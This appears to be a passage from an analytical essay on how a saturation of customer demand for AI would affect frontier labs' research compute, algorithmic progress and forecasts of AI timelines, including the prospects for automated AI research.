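The world total assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five labs had half of them. The rest of the world's chips have uses such as running open-weight models, image generators and social media recommendation systems.

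OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. Research made up about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. At Minimax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese labs, it made up 79% and 95% respectively in the part of the year covered by their published accounts. Labs with few customers use most of their compute for research, and that share falls as sales grow.

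### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Strong demand pays for more chips, but customers also use chips that researchers could have had. In 2025 the first effect was much larger at OpenAI. The company had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Even if research had gone from using every chip to using only half of them, its computing power would have more than doubled.

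If demand for compute saturated, labs would have spare chips for research and could rent more for the same money, but they would struggle to pay for the next generation of data centers.

These effects take different amounts of time. In an invented example, a lab starts with 100 units of compute and uses half for research. Chips it has already ordered bring the total to 250 after a year, whatever happens to demand. After that, its compute grows 2.5-fold a year if demand is strong and 1.2-fold if demand has saturated. Customers use 60% of the compute if demand is strong and 20% if it has saturated.

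| Compute for research | Strong demand | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 100 | 200 |
| After two years | 250 | 240 |
| After five years | 3,900 | 410 |

Saturation doubles a lab's research compute in the first year, but its advantage over a lab with strong demand is gone by the second. After five years, the lab with strong demand has more than nine times as much research compute. Lower chip rents make little difference to this result. If rents halved, a lab could lease twice as many chips with the same budget, but that is a one-time gain. At these growth rates, the lab with strong demand would make up a twofold difference in less than a year.

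The first-year gain also depends on having enough money. If Anthropic's revenue fell by 60% from its third-quarter level, its compute bill would be about 1.5 times its revenue, as it was in 2025. Investors covered the gap in 2025 because they expected rapid growth. After a fall in revenue, they would be more likely to insist that the company give up some of its chips.

Over one year, flat spending with rising token use could be worse for research than falling token use, at least at a lab with plenty of cash. In the previous section's example, flat spending means customers need 25% more compute but pay no more for it, so the lab has fewer spare chips. Over five years, flat spending is better for research than falling token use because the lab's revenue holds steady.

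Labs can also choose to give research less compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs slow AI progress by moving chips from research to serving customers. In its hypothetical example, research to improve capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. Strong demand would make this easier to afford, because a lab could sell the compute its researchers gave up.

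### How long would a thousandfold gain take?

Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic progress into one measure, effective compute. If a lab has twice as much compute and its methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold. With compute growing c-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing a-fold, the time to a thousandfold gain is:

years = log(1000) ÷ log(c × a)

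The first row below uses a rate of 2.5 for compute, close to the recent growth in the world's supply. It uses a rate of 6 for algorithmic progress, as estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The other rows show what could happen if demand saturated.

| | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 |
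| Compute slows | 1.2-fold | 6-fold | 3.5 |
| Algorithmic progress also halves | 1.2-fold | 3-fold | 5.4 |
| Algorithmic progress slows as much as compute | 1.2-fold | 1.43-fold | 12.8 |

The effect of saturation on AI timelines depends mostly on how much algorithmic progress needs growing compute. Slower compute growth adds less than a year to timelines if algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, almost three years if a shortage of experiments halves that rate, and ten years if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

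Growth of 1.2-fold a year would be a severe slowdown. If annual spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of computing power would still grow. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, if compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, growth would slow to 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.4-fold by the fourth, ignoring retirements. If algorithmic progress continued at sixfold a year, a thousandfold combined gain would take 3.1 years.

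The sixfold rate is uncertain too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold, the slowdown in compute alone would lengthen the wait from 3.2 years to 4.8. If algorithms contribute less than the table assumes, a shortage of chips matters more.

### Can researchers or AI replace compute?

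A lab with less compute could make up for it with more research labor, human or AI, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. How well this works again depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between labor and compute. If σ is above 1, plentiful labor can largely replace compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits the results, however much the lab has of the other.

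Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the labs used far more compute per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor can easily replace compute.

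But researchers often need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run instead of measuring its compute. The price of each experiment rose faster than pay. They then estimated σ at −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

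The table shows why the difference matters if a lab gets ten or a hundred times as much research labor, perhaps from AI agents, but no more compute. The first and last rows use the same form of equation as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weights on labor and compute. The middle row, where σ is 1, uses labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

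| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 3.5 times as much | 13 times as much |
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and had to estimate much of the data on pay and chips. They also assumed that every lab always spent a third as much compute on experiments as on training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments. The assumption especially weakens the second version, because it holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run.

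*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a more direct view by estimating how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. At that rate, a lab whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year can run 25% more of these projects each year, while a lab whose compute grows 1.2-fold can run 40% fewer. But Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically, since some ideas need little compute.

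Some innovations also become more useful as models get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that stopped increasing the size of its training runs would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks this has little effect on the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, because labs probably measure progress every few months at close to their current scale.

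### Kaplan's account

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov points out in a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

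That is little compute for a company of Anthropic's size. If each of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could do 10^26 operations in two and a half days. Saturation would therefore hardly limit the training of models like these.

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because labs discover better algorithms by running experiments, and those experiments can take far more compute than the final training run. A lab could get most of its progress from algorithms and still slow down sharply if its compute stopped growing. We can't tell from Kaplan's account how sharply, since Anthropic's compute has grown rapidly throughout.

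### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, because they assume that experiments are the main constraint on research. New ideas also get harder to find, so algorithms improve at a constant rate only if experimental compute keeps growing at a constant rate. Over time this gives a simple rule:

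growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research compute

The last row of the thousandfold table is based on the assumption that if the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, that of the time horizon halves too. A drop in compute growth from 2.5-fold to 1.2-fold a year would then lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to almost three years.

They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily, becoming about 2.8 times as long with each tenfold increase in compute, though the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

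The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with no slowdown |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, half the time | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of the time | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, half the time, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

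Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

The dates already look too late. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, METR's revised data show time horizons growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, models would go from day-long to month-long tasks in 16 months, probably before OpenAI's projected slowdown began. The post predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks, takes up a large share of labs' compute. Any slowdown would then affect longer tasks and higher reliability the most.

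*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the growth of time horizons somewhat but labs partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will speed up research substantially once models can do tasks that take people tens of hours.

Epoch AI thinks labs' compute growth will probably have to slow even if customers' demand stays strong. OpenAI has quadrupled its compute each year, while the world total has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and both trends continued, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world more than doubled its capital spending on AI every year. Epoch AI estimates that this spending will be perhaps $1 trillion in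 2027, and doubts it could keep growing that fast unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. It still expects no "wall" in progress, since labs can keep training better models on a fixed amount of compute.

Saturation would make this slowdown happen sooner. It could delay AI progress by many years compared with a future in which compute keeps quadrupling, but part of that delay would probably happen even without saturation.

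The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which AI first speeds up coding, and the compute available for experiments then becomes the main constraint. Progress after that depends heavily on research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. A lab with good taste learns more from each experiment, so slower growth in compute would delay progress less if AI models developed that skill quickly.

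### Would automated research make customers less important?

If AI could do all of a lab's research, better models might discover better algorithms, which would produce still better models without more chips. In this scenario, called a software-only intelligence explosion, customers' spending would matter much less, because the lab would need only enough money to keep running the chips it already had.

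Whitfill and Wu work out when AI progress could explode. If labor can replace compute, the extra research done by AI must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they consider possible. If labor can't replace compute, each discovery must make the next one easier, so that progress speeds up even when research effort stays the same. They find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

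*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close the industry is to the point where AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or staff. It measures AI capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many tests. To reach that point, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising. While it stays below 15%, labs need growing compute, and so growing revenue, to keep progress accelerating.

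Cunningham and colleagues emphasize how uncertain both figures are. They also model the link from revenue to research, in which more capable AI raises economic output and some of the extra output pays for more chips. So automated research could both bring in more money from customers and reduce the need for that money.

AI already does a large part of the work at some labs. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). But AI-driven research used only about 12% of the company's research compute in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

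METR estimated in November that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50%, because Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more compute as well. In Tadepalli's formula, making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress 2.1-fold if compute stays the same and fourfold if compute also quadruples. On this view, much of the benefit of automated research depends on having the money to buy more chips.

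The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that automation explains any of the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the speedup. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, possibly because the company made the same change in training methods a year later.

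*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, also estimates a small effect. It suggests that AI makes engineers at leading labs about 1.6 times as fast, but makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labor, and progress also depends on compute.

More optimistic models often leave out limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI can replace human researchers but explicitly sets aside whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments could stop the process.

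Automation could offset saturation without producing an explosion. In the thousandfold example, doubling algorithmic progress from sixfold to twelvefold a year would make up for compute growth falling to 1.2-fold, and the gain would again take 2.6 years. Saturation might help at first by making spare chips cheap for labs that want to run research agents. But a lab would need to double its algorithmic progress within the first year or two. After that, slower compute growth would leave it with fewer chips for research than it would have had under strong demand.
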